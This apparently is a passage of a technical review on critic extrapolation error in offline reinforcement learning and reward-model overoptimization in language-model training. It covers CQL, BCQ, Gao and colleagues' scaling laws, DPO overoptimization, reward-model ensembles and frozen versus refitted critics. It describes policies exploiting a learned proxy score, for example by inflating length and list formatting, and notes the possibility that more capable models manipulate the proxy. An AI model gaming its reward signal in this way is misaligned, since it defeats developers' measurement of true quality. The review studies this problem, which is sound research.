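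They then found that bootstrapping amplified the problem but was not its main cause. When they computed the passive agent's targets with the active agent's critic, the passive critic no longer overestimated relative to the active one, but it still learned effectively only in the easiest games, such as Pong.

In another variant, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained agent, froze the original, and kept training the copy on new data that the original collected. In one version, the copy's critic learned to predict the original's returns without bootstrapping. It was accurate for the original's usual actions but misjudged rarer ones, and a policy that picked the critic's highest-rated action did far worse than the original. Low error on the starting policy's own behaviour is therefore a poor test of whether a critic is safe to maximize, but it is usually the only kind of test available to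 a developer who freezes a critic.

When 10 to 20 percent of the passive agent's training data came from its own actions, the performance gap between it and the active agent shrank substantially, and at 50 percent the gap disappeared. Extra updates on the active agent's data made the passive agent perform worse. When the passive agent reused all of the active agent's layers except the last and trained only that layer, it did about as well as the active agent. A critic with fewer trainable parameters seems less prone to bad extrapolation, at least when the fixed layers come from an agent that learned by acting.

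### When a frozen critic beats a refitted one

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that an offline critic often shouldn't be updated as the policy changes. They estimated Q once for the behaviour policy, which produced the log, and froze it. The Bellman targets for this estimate use the behaviour policy's own next actions, which the log covers. They then trained a new policy to raise the frozen critic's value, with a limit on how far it could move from the behaviour policy, and stopped without re-estimating Q. They call this one step, meaning one round of policy improvement, which can include many gradient updates.

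They compared it with two methods that refit the critic on the same log. The multi-step method repeats the whole round several times, and the iterative method alternates single updates of the critic and the policy. All three used the same code and the same kind of limit, a KL penalty. The tasks came from D4RL, a standard collection of offline logs. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. "Medium" logs come from a partly trained policy. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

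| Task and log | One-step (frozen critic) | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
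| Walker2d, random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

The frozen critic scored clearly higher on all three medium logs. In a wider comparison, the best of three one-step variants beat the best iterative score from an earlier benchmark study on 10 of 16 logs. That comparison is weaker because published scores for the same method can differ a lot. For conservative Q-learning, an iterative method described below, two papers report 58.0 and 86.6 on the medium Hopper log, and the higher score would beat every one-step result on that log. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also chose the strength of the limit from six values by testing policies in the real simulator, which a developer with only logged data couldn't do.

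Their explanation treats the critic's errors as if they were rewards. Write ε(s, a) for the error that the fit leaves at each state and action, and suppose it stays the same at every refit because the log does. Then

$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the sum starts from s and a. The second term is the total false reward that the policy would collect.

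For example, suppose the critic's fit leaves an error of +0.1 per step in one poorly covered region and none elsewhere. The behaviour policy spends 1 percent of its time there, so at a discount of 0.99 its total false reward is about 0.1. A policy that stays in the region collects a false reward of 10. The first critic estimates only what the behaviour policy would collect, so it favours actions that lead to the region only weakly. The improved policy goes there a little more often, the next critic includes the extra false reward, and the next policy update favours the region more strongly.

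To test this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues took policies from different points in an iterative run and fitted new critics to them, using a separate log from the same behaviour policy. The squared errors of these critics tended to rise as the policies moved away from the data, so the drift alone increased error. But the new critics did not have the upward bias of the critic used in training. That bias came from repeatedly optimizing the policy against estimates from the same data.

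In this comparison, refitting the critic sped up exploitation because the policy could exploit the same errors over more future steps. New outcome data could have exposed those errors.

One advantage of refitting the critic on the log is that its values can reflect the new policy's improvement at later choices. The behaviour policy's Q is the expected return when the new policy chooses one action and the behaviour policy chooses all the rest. Suppose a task needs five correct choices in a row, with four options each time, and the behaviour policy chooses at random. After a correct first choice, the chance of success is still only (1/4)⁴, or 0.4 percent. After a wrong first choice it is zero, and a difference this small is easily lost in a noisy critic's errors. Once the policy has improved at the later choices, a refitted critic's values for correct and wrong first choices differ much more.

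This fits the results on random logs, where refitting more than doubled the HalfCheetah score. Random behaviour also covers more actions, so the errors should be smaller. But when Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and medium HalfCheetah data, the one-step method needed surprisingly little medium data to score higher.

A frozen critic works only if the policy's movement is limited. Ostrovski and colleagues set no such limit, and their policies collapsed even with an accurate critic of the starting policy. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments, the one-step method tolerated weaker limits than the other two methods, but all three performed about the same under very strong limits.

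Goo and Niekum (2021) found the same dependence in *You Only Evaluate Once*. They also evaluated only the behaviour policy, then trained a policy to choose the actions the critic rated highest. On the medium Hopper dataset, the trained policy scored 2.7 without a safeguard and 71.9 with a penalty on overrated actions. On medium Walker2d, the scores were −0.2 and 74.1.

The critic without the penalty accurately predicted the values of logged actions. When one consistent policy produces the whole log, the state almost determines the action, so a critic can predict returns from the state alone. A critic that does this gives bad actions about the same value as good ones. Logs that mixed data from many stages of training caused less trouble, and the critic without the penalty scored 30.6 on one such log for Hopper.

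Goo and Niekum fix the estimate of the behaviour policy's returns but keep training Q while a policy searches for actions that Q overrates, so their critic isn't strictly frozen, despite the paper's title. Each time the policy finds such an action, the penalty lowers its value. The critic therefore changes in response to the policy without receiving any new outcomes. This worked because the update could only lower suspicious values, though it could not establish whether any of those actions were good.

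### Pessimism

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have mostly addressed extrapolation error with pessimism, assuming that an action is bad unless the logged data contains evidence otherwise. A developer can build this assumption into the critic or the policy.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put it into the critic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

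$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The states come from the log, β is the behaviour policy, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is a smooth version of the highest value at a state, and the second is the average value of the logged actions. Minimizing the difference lowers the critic's highest values and raises its values for logged actions.

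In the driving example, the critic rates braking at 5 and accelerating at 8. The smooth maximum is 8.05, so the penalty is 3.05 times α. Its gradient lowers the value of accelerating with a weight of 0.95 and raises the value of braking with the same weight. The squared error keeps the value of braking near 5, because the log contains its real consequences, but nothing keeps the value of accelerating from falling. By the time that value reaches 2, the weight is below 0.05 and the penalty barely lowers it further.

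Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the critic's average value for the policy's own choices is no higher than their true value, though it may still overrate individual actions. The proof covers critics that store a separate value for each state and action, and the paper extends it to linear critics and some neural networks, but not to deep networks in general. In tests on three Hopper logs, CQL's predictions were between 7 and 43 points below the true return. Kumar and colleagues also tried a common safeguard, taking the lowest prediction of 2 to 20 critics, and those predictions were too high by about 2,500 to 26 trillion.

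CQL's advantage was largest on logs that mixed good and bad behaviour. On a mixture of random and expert data for Walker2d, it scored 91.1, while the best of the other methods scored 2.7. CQL lowers the critic's value estimates, but low estimates can still rank actions wrongly, so it works only to the extent that it lowers the estimates for bad actions more than those for good ones.

Policy constraints keep the policy away from the critic's errors without correcting them. BCQ, introduced by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a second network to imitate the logged actions. At each state it samples ten actions from this network, adjusts each slightly and picks the one with the highest Q. The method reduces to imitation with one sample and no adjustment, and becomes Q-learning, with its extrapolation error, when samples and adjustments are unlimited. BCQ was the only method in their experiments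 that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task. On the expert data, allowing larger adjustments lowered its scores and made its values less stable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used KL penalties, a softer form of the same constraint.

Fujimoto and colleagues also support the constraint with a proof. They show that in a deterministic environment, a policy has zero extrapolation error under every possible reward function if and only if it uses only state-action pairs from the log. The result assumes a critic that stores a separate value for each pair. Text generation is deterministic in this sense, but the condition would confine a language model to responses already in the log.

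Both kinds of pessimism can prevent real improvement. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's scores on two mixtures of random and expert data fell as the share of random data rose. A likely reason is that the penalty raises the value of actions that are common in the log, including bad ones.

Goo and Niekum also argue that CQL is too pessimistic. They changed CQL to evaluate only the behaviour policy and got similar results overall (32.0 instead of 31.7 on medium Hopper, but 65 instead of 78.8 on medium Walker2d). They conclude that the heavy penalty had already cancelled the benefit of iterating. The result could equally mean that iterating helps little on these logs, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues' results suggest.

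### Where the errors lie

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examines which unseen actions cause value errors, distinguishing those that lie between logged actions from those that lie beyond them all. If the log contains steering angles of 0.2 and 0.6, the critic has data on both sides of 0.4 but on only one side of 1.0. Beyond the logged actions, common neural networks tend to extrapolate in a straight line. If the predicted value is still rising by 2 per unit at 0.6, a straight line makes it 0.8 higher at 1.0, regardless of the true value there.

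The paper tests this by fitting a critic once to the behaviour policy, then training a new policy to maximize the critic's values without a constraint. On the medium Hopper log, the average action size rose from 0.62 of the maximum possible in the logged data to 0.95 under the new policy. On three other logs, it rose from between 0.81 and 0.84 to 0.98 or 0.99. Layer normalization, a common way to stabilize networks, limits how high the critic's values can go but barely changed the size of the new policy's actions (0.94 on Hopper).

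The paper's method, PARS, changes the slope instead. It combines layer normalization with much larger rewards, which makes the network distinguish more sharply between logged and unlogged actions, so raising the value of a logged action raises the values of unlogged ones less. It also trains the critic to output the lowest possible value for impossible actions, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed range, so that values curve downward toward them. PARS matched or beat earlier methods across the D4RL tasks, but it keeps an imitation term in the policy's training and can use up to ten critics, so its results don't show that fixing the slope is enough. Tokens are discrete and have no outer edge, so a developer can't use this approach to locate where a language-model critic is unreliable.

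Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the next action used in the Bellman target. They train two critics and use half the difference between the critics' predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Before computing the target, they shift the policy's next action a short distance in the direction that increases the average prediction minus this uncertainty. The maximum shift shrinks to zero during training. Adding this step improved two existing offline methods on D4RL.

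The proof that the values converge is less convincing. It assumes that any two critics' values are closer together at an action with less uncertainty, which doesn't follow.

On D4RL, current methods control extrapolation error well enough to learn good policies by staying near the log or lowering values away from it, but none of them supplies the outcomes missing from the log. Disagreement between critics doesn't reveal every error, because critics trained on the same log can make the same mistake. Fujimoto and colleagues trained policies to choose the actions on which 4 or 10 critics agreed most. The values became stable, but the policies still strayed from the expert's actions. According to the 2025 paper, using more critics as the only safeguard can require up to 500 of them.

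## How true performance rises and then falls under a fixed learned score

Unlike someone working from a fixed log, a developer training a language model can generate new responses at will, but usually lacks a trustworthy way to score them. Developers commonly use a frozen reward model instead, which keeps scoring the policy's responses as they drift away from those in the reward model's training data.

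*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to systematically measure how the true score changes during this drift.

### A reward model in place of people

Tracking the true score with human raters would take very many comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of one reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They held out 10 percent of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

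They then optimized against each frozen proxy in two ways, best-of-n sampling and PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without training the policy. A larger n means stronger optimization. The KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. The PPO runs mostly used a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty. They follow arrangement (b) from earlier, with the proxy as the frozen reward model.

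One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning response was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100, the winner was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the trend is clear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also rated the pothole answer above the sponge answer, so it clearly makes errors too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

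### The two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the average gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of α and β for each method. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error, but the best-of-n law then passed a real test. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning law has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

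Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (One figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the location of the maximum.) For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

The paper shows the fitted α and β only in graphs, so the values used here are illustrative. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 0.75. With α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, reinforcement learning peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats, with a gain of 1.11.

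The shape of each curve around its peak doesn't depend on α or β, so the laws also give how much true performance falls when optimization continues past the peak.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Best-of-n, share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Same | 100% | 100% |
| 2 times | 83% | 92% |
| 4 times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

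Under both laws, optimizing moderately past the peak lowers the true score only slightly. In the PPO runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the true score peaks at step 1,000, the RL law implies that it returns to its starting level around step 2,700.

PPO used much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. When compared by gain in proxy score, the two methods looked similar, although PPO began with a wider gap between proxy and gold and reached a higher gold peak. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimization methods. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the largest possible reward gain for any given KL divergence and compared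 it with results on a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and two other training methods fell well short of it. Much of the KL divergence in a PPO run apparently comes from changes that don't raise the reward, which helps explain why PPO used more of it than best-of-n.

### What moved the peak

Proxy size had the clearest effect. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For PPO, a single α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed, falling as the proxy grew. Because β appears in an exponent, small changes in it move the peak a long way. In the example above, lowering β from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from 55 nats to 245 and raises the gain from 1.11 to 1.88.

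Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same data left it unchanged.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold, though one might have expected the more capable policy to find the proxy's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes and warned that much more capable models might manipulate the proxy in ways that break the trend. Adding a KL penalty also did not change the gold score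 at a given KL divergence.

These experiments measure how fast a policy exploits a frozen proxy, but they don't include a co-trained proxy for comparison. Gao and colleagues extended their law to refreshed reward models only by calculation, not by experiment. The curves therefore can't show whether freezing the proxy made true performance fall sooner.

### Why ordinary noise does not explain the fall

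Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It covers several mechanisms, and the mildest can't produce the curve that Gao and colleagues observed.

Suppose the proxy score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Then the average true score of responses with proxy score x is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z = x] = x\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

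If the two variances are equal, responses with a proxy score of 2 have an average true score of 1, and those with a proxy score of 4 average 2. Half of the gain in proxy score comes from noise, but the average true score never falls as the proxy score rises. This is called regressional Goodhart. Gao and colleagues prove the formula for normal noise and show that it holds approximately for noise confined to a small range.

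For true performance to fall, the proxy must make a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy is reliable on its training data but fails outside it. Suppose every answer in the comparisons has fewer than 300 words, and within that range longer answers are better. A proxy that adds a point for every 100 words ranks all the training pairs correctly. If quality declines beyond 300 words, the proxy still rewards longer answers, so the policy learns to write worse ones. The offline critics that extrapolated linearly beyond the logged actions failed in the same way. Gao and colleagues interpret β as reflecting how badly the proxy extrapolates, which would explain why β is smaller for larger proxies, but they didn't test this separately.

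Errors unrelated to quality can also make true quality fall if they are rare and large. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact, except that it overrates a random one in 1,000 responses by 10 points. Best-of-n then gives an average true quality of about 2.3 for n = 100, 0.9 for n = 3,000 and 2.5 for n = 100,000. With 100 responses, usually none is overrated. With 3,000, usually a few are, and one of them wins even if it is mediocre. With 100,000, about 100 are overrated, and the best of those is good.

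This example shows that a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) needs a further assumption. The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows four outcomes as best-of-n gets stronger. The true score can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem rules out more than one turning point, and with at most one, the best n would be easy to search for. It is stated for any bounded true reward, but the true quality in the example above rises, falls and rises again, and would still do so if quality were limited to between −5 and 5. For best-of-n, it is enough to assume that the average true score changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

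### How much optimization the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats, they prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

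$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The data term, log(2pM), comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about any others. About 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt, and the best of m normal draws is at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. With 50,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data term is 6.9, so no method can gain more than about 3.7σ, even with a KL budget above 6.9 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ. This suggests letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

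Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, they found the peak gold score over best-of-n runs with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57.1 percent for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0 percent, and the difference between the two logarithmic fits was statistically significant only for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. They didn't train any policies, so whether PPO follows the same law is still an open question.

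Their theory explains why the true score has a ceiling but not why it falls. The proxy in their proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Any policy's expected proxy score therefore equals its expected true score, so the true score can level off but can't drop while the proxy score rises. A fall requires a reward model that scores unfamiliar responses higher than its data justify.

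Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how strongly optimization amplifies that optimism. A policy that exactly maximizes the proxy score minus λ times the KL divergence gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Overrating a response by 1 point therefore multiplies its weight by e^(1/λ), which is 2.7 for λ = 1 and 55 for λ = 0.25. They conclude that the loss in true score grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. That describes the change in the weights well, but the loss can't exceed the range of the true score, so its growth must eventually level off.

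### The same curve in direct preference methods

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against the reference policy's. The log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's serves as an implicit reward. DPO therefore uses no frozen proxy to score new responses, but it still trains on fixed comparisons.

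Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that performance also rises and then falls with DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Runs that allowed a large KL divergence often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so these results don't favour either law.

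The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This effect of model size needn't conflict with the earlier finding about policy size, because in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so enlarging it also improves the proxy. Proxy size moved the peak in the PPO experiments too.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that constrain the policy too little. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, equally likely under the reference policy, and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probability. A policy can achieve this by splitting its probability evenly between A and B, or by putting almost all of it on C, which appears in neither comparison, and splitting the rest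 evenly between A and B.

True performance still falls when the policy trains on fresh responses if the labels come from a frozen model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with online DPO. The current policy wrote new pairs of stories, and a frozen language model, the judge, picked the better one. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the gold ratings. With one 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering, the policy's gold rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that 302-point gap means the gold model would pick the peak policy's story over the later policy's about 85 percent of the time.

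The judge's accuracy on a fixed test set predicted this outcome poorly. Training raised that judge's agreement with the gold model from 60.0 to 83.2 percent. Its policy peaked higher than one trained with the original judge, but at step 460 it rated lower (501 against 542). Judges that reasoned first were also more accurate at every size than judges that answered immediately, but the immediate judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well, and these results are a reason not to rely on that finding.

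### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, combining several should expose some of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a setup close to that of Gao and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, 25 percent of the comparisons had wrong labels. Their ensembles had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and compared the results.

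Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big],$$

where the average runs over the plausible scores r for a response and λ is again the weight of the KL penalty. A very large λ gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. If four proxies score a response at 2 and the fifth scores it at 0, the mean is 1.6, the minimum is 0, and the formula with λ = 1 gives 1.18. If all five wrongly score it at 2, every rule gives 2.

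With best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues found that true performance did not fall for up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence, when they combined the ensemble's scores using the minimum or a variance penalty. It still fell with the mean when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization over 3,000 steps but removed it only in combination with a small KL penalty. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20 percent under the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently been moving toward responses that only some of the reward models overrated. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output heads reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models while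 using fewer resources.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then used human preference data to turn each one into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

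Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that shared one. In best-of-n summarization with the largest reward models, the summaries they selected beat the starting policy's in 90 percent of comparisons, against 87.3 percent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3 percent for single models. With PPO, the score from a larger reward model used for evaluation still fell in some runs. This happened most often with single models and least often with the separately pretrained ensembles, for which it happened only at the smallest size. But the larger model was trained on the same preference data, and overoptimization was greater when measured with a second evaluator that was not trained on those data.

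Some errors remained because every member of the ensemble shared them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8 percent in the preference data to roughly 50 percent. Summaries doubled in length and contained more text copied from the source. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries with fewer numbers. The members' scores differed on borderline cases near their training data, but far from it they extrapolated in the same direction, so their agreement was not evidence that the scores were correct.

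Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved a version of this result. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean score approaches the policy trained on the average of all such reward models, at a rate proportional to 1/√n for n members. If the errors average to zero, this is the policy that the true reward would produce. If the members share a bias, adding more of them only brings the policy closer to one trained on the biased score. The proof is consistent with both sets of 2023 experiments, but the paper includes no ensemble experiment.

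Another method measures directly how unusual a response is, without relying on disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for atypical responses from the reward model's score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell without the penalty. Adding the penalty eliminated the fall. The penalty had been trained on GSM8K, where typicality is a good sign that a response is sound. Like pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, the penalty can also reject a response that is unusual because it is better.

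## Frozen and updated critics compared

Several papers compare a frozen learned score with an updated one, a comparison missing from Gao and colleagues' experiments. In the most direct comparison, by Han and colleagues, a flow language model collapsed on Game24 with a frozen critic but not with a refitted one.

### One critic, frozen and refitted

Both runs started from the same policy and the same critic, which Han and colleagues had trained on about 16,000 checked responses. In each of 1,500 iterations, the policy took one small step toward higher critic output. In the refitted run, the policy also wrote 32 new responses per iteration, a program checked them, and the critic's final component, which holds under 1 percent of its parameters, took two training steps on recent outcomes. In the frozen run, that component stayed fixed. Neither run used a KL penalty or PPO's clipping rule, so only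 the size of each update limited how far the policy moved in the frozen run.

The critic outputs a logit, the logarithm of the odds of success. A logit of 0 means a 50 percent chance of success, and a logit of 3 means about 95 percent. At iteration 250, the frozen critic's average output on the training batch was about 3 logits, and 78 percent of the batch succeeded. By iteration 1,500, the average was over 80 logits, which corresponds to a predicted chance of failure below one in 10³⁴, but none of the batch succeeded.

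The critic may still have been accurate at iteration 250, when 78 percent of responses succeeded and its average output was about 3 logits. A critic that gave 5 logits to the successful responses and −4 to the rest would be accurate and have about the same average. The large error may have appeared only as the policy moved further.

On held-out responses from the starting policy, the critic's predictions had a 0.93 correlation with the outcomes. When it ranked several responses to one problem, its top choice was correct 94 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a random choice. Both runs shared this critic, so its initial accuracy can't explain why only one of them collapsed. As in Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the starting policy's behaviour did not predict failure.

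The refitted critic received 48,000 new outcomes over 1,500 iterations, three times as many as in its initial training. But Han and colleagues report that training the frozen critic on more responses from the starting policy did not prevent the collapse. The source of the outcomes therefore seems to matter more than their number, although the paper gives no figures for this control.

Another experiment shows that testing critics on a fixed policy can reveal little about how they affect training. Han and colleagues compared two critics that differed only in the design of the final component. On the starting policy's responses, the two were equally accurate and implied similar updates. But when both were refitted during training, one policy reached 51.2 percent on Game24 and the other 58.2 percent. When they swapped the critics at iteration 250, each policy ended up at the level typical of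 its new critic.

The speed of the collapse is harder to generalize. Han and colleagues found that the policy exploited a frozen critic within a few hundred updates, but their policy followed the critic's gradient directly. Methods such as DVPO and RFPO update on sampled tokens, so they should need more samples to find the same error. The flow model's objective may also have sped up the collapse, because it maximized the logit of success rather than the probability, whose gradient is smaller by a factor of V(1 − V). That factor is 0.045 at 3 logits and 0.00005 at 10, so a policy trained on the probability would receive a weaker signal as the critic's prediction approached 1. The AdamW optimizer would offset some of this weakening because it rescales small gradients.

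Han and colleagues also tested how far a single direction from the starting critic stays useful. They moved the starting policy once along the critic's average gradient, varying the length of the step relative to the distance a policy moves when trained with a refitted critic. On Game24, a step of a quarter or half that distance raised accuracy by more than 4 points, while a step of the full distance changed it by −1.2 points, which is within the noise. On Countdown, a similar arithmetic puzzle, a step of the full distance still raised accuracy by 3.9 points. The critic's initial direction was therefore useful over a substantial distance, but this test doesn't predict when a frozen run will collapse, because a frozen critic gives a new direction at each new policy.

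### How refitting works, and how often it is needed

Refitting the critic helps because the policy's own responses provide evidence about the prefixes it has started to produce. In the earlier arithmetic example, the critic rates the prefix ending in "320" at 0.95, although its true value is 0.1. If the policy writes "320" a quarter of the time, about 256 responses in a batch of 1,024 will contain that prefix, and only about 26 of those will be correct. Refitting the critic on these outcomes will lower its value for "320" to roughly 0.1, and the policy will stop favouring it.

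When the policy learns from sampled tokens, every sample that could reinforce an error in the critic also provides an outcome that can correct it. Refitting the critic on a fixed log adds no new outcomes, which is why the one-step offline methods could do better by not refitting it.

The correction also has to be made in time. In the earlier two-option model, one parameter controls the log-odds and the learning rate is 1. Suppose the critic rates a bad option 0.5 above a good one, and the policy starts by choosing the bad option 1 percent of the time.

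| Steps since the last refit | Probability of the bad option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 1.3% |
| 200 | 16% |
| 300 | 97% |

With 1,024 responses per step, a refit after 50 steps can use nearly 600 examples of the bad option, and the policy has barely changed. A refit after 300 steps comes too late to prevent the bad option from becoming dominant, and the policy now samples the good option only 3 percent of the time. The policy can still recover. If the corrected critic scores the good option 0.5 higher, the policy needs about 84 more steps to return to an even split.

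A critic that trains often can still be out of date if its training data is old. Han and colleagues refitted their critic after every policy step, but on the latest 16,384 outcomes, which spanned 512 iterations. If the policy had entered a new region 50 iterations earlier, only about 10 percent of those outcomes would come from that region. They accepted this because the policy moved slowly. Every ten iterations, they checked how well the critic separated successes from failures among the newest 256 outcomes. If it scored a random success above a random failure less than 90 percent of the time, they trained it for eight extra steps.

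### Out-of-date advice

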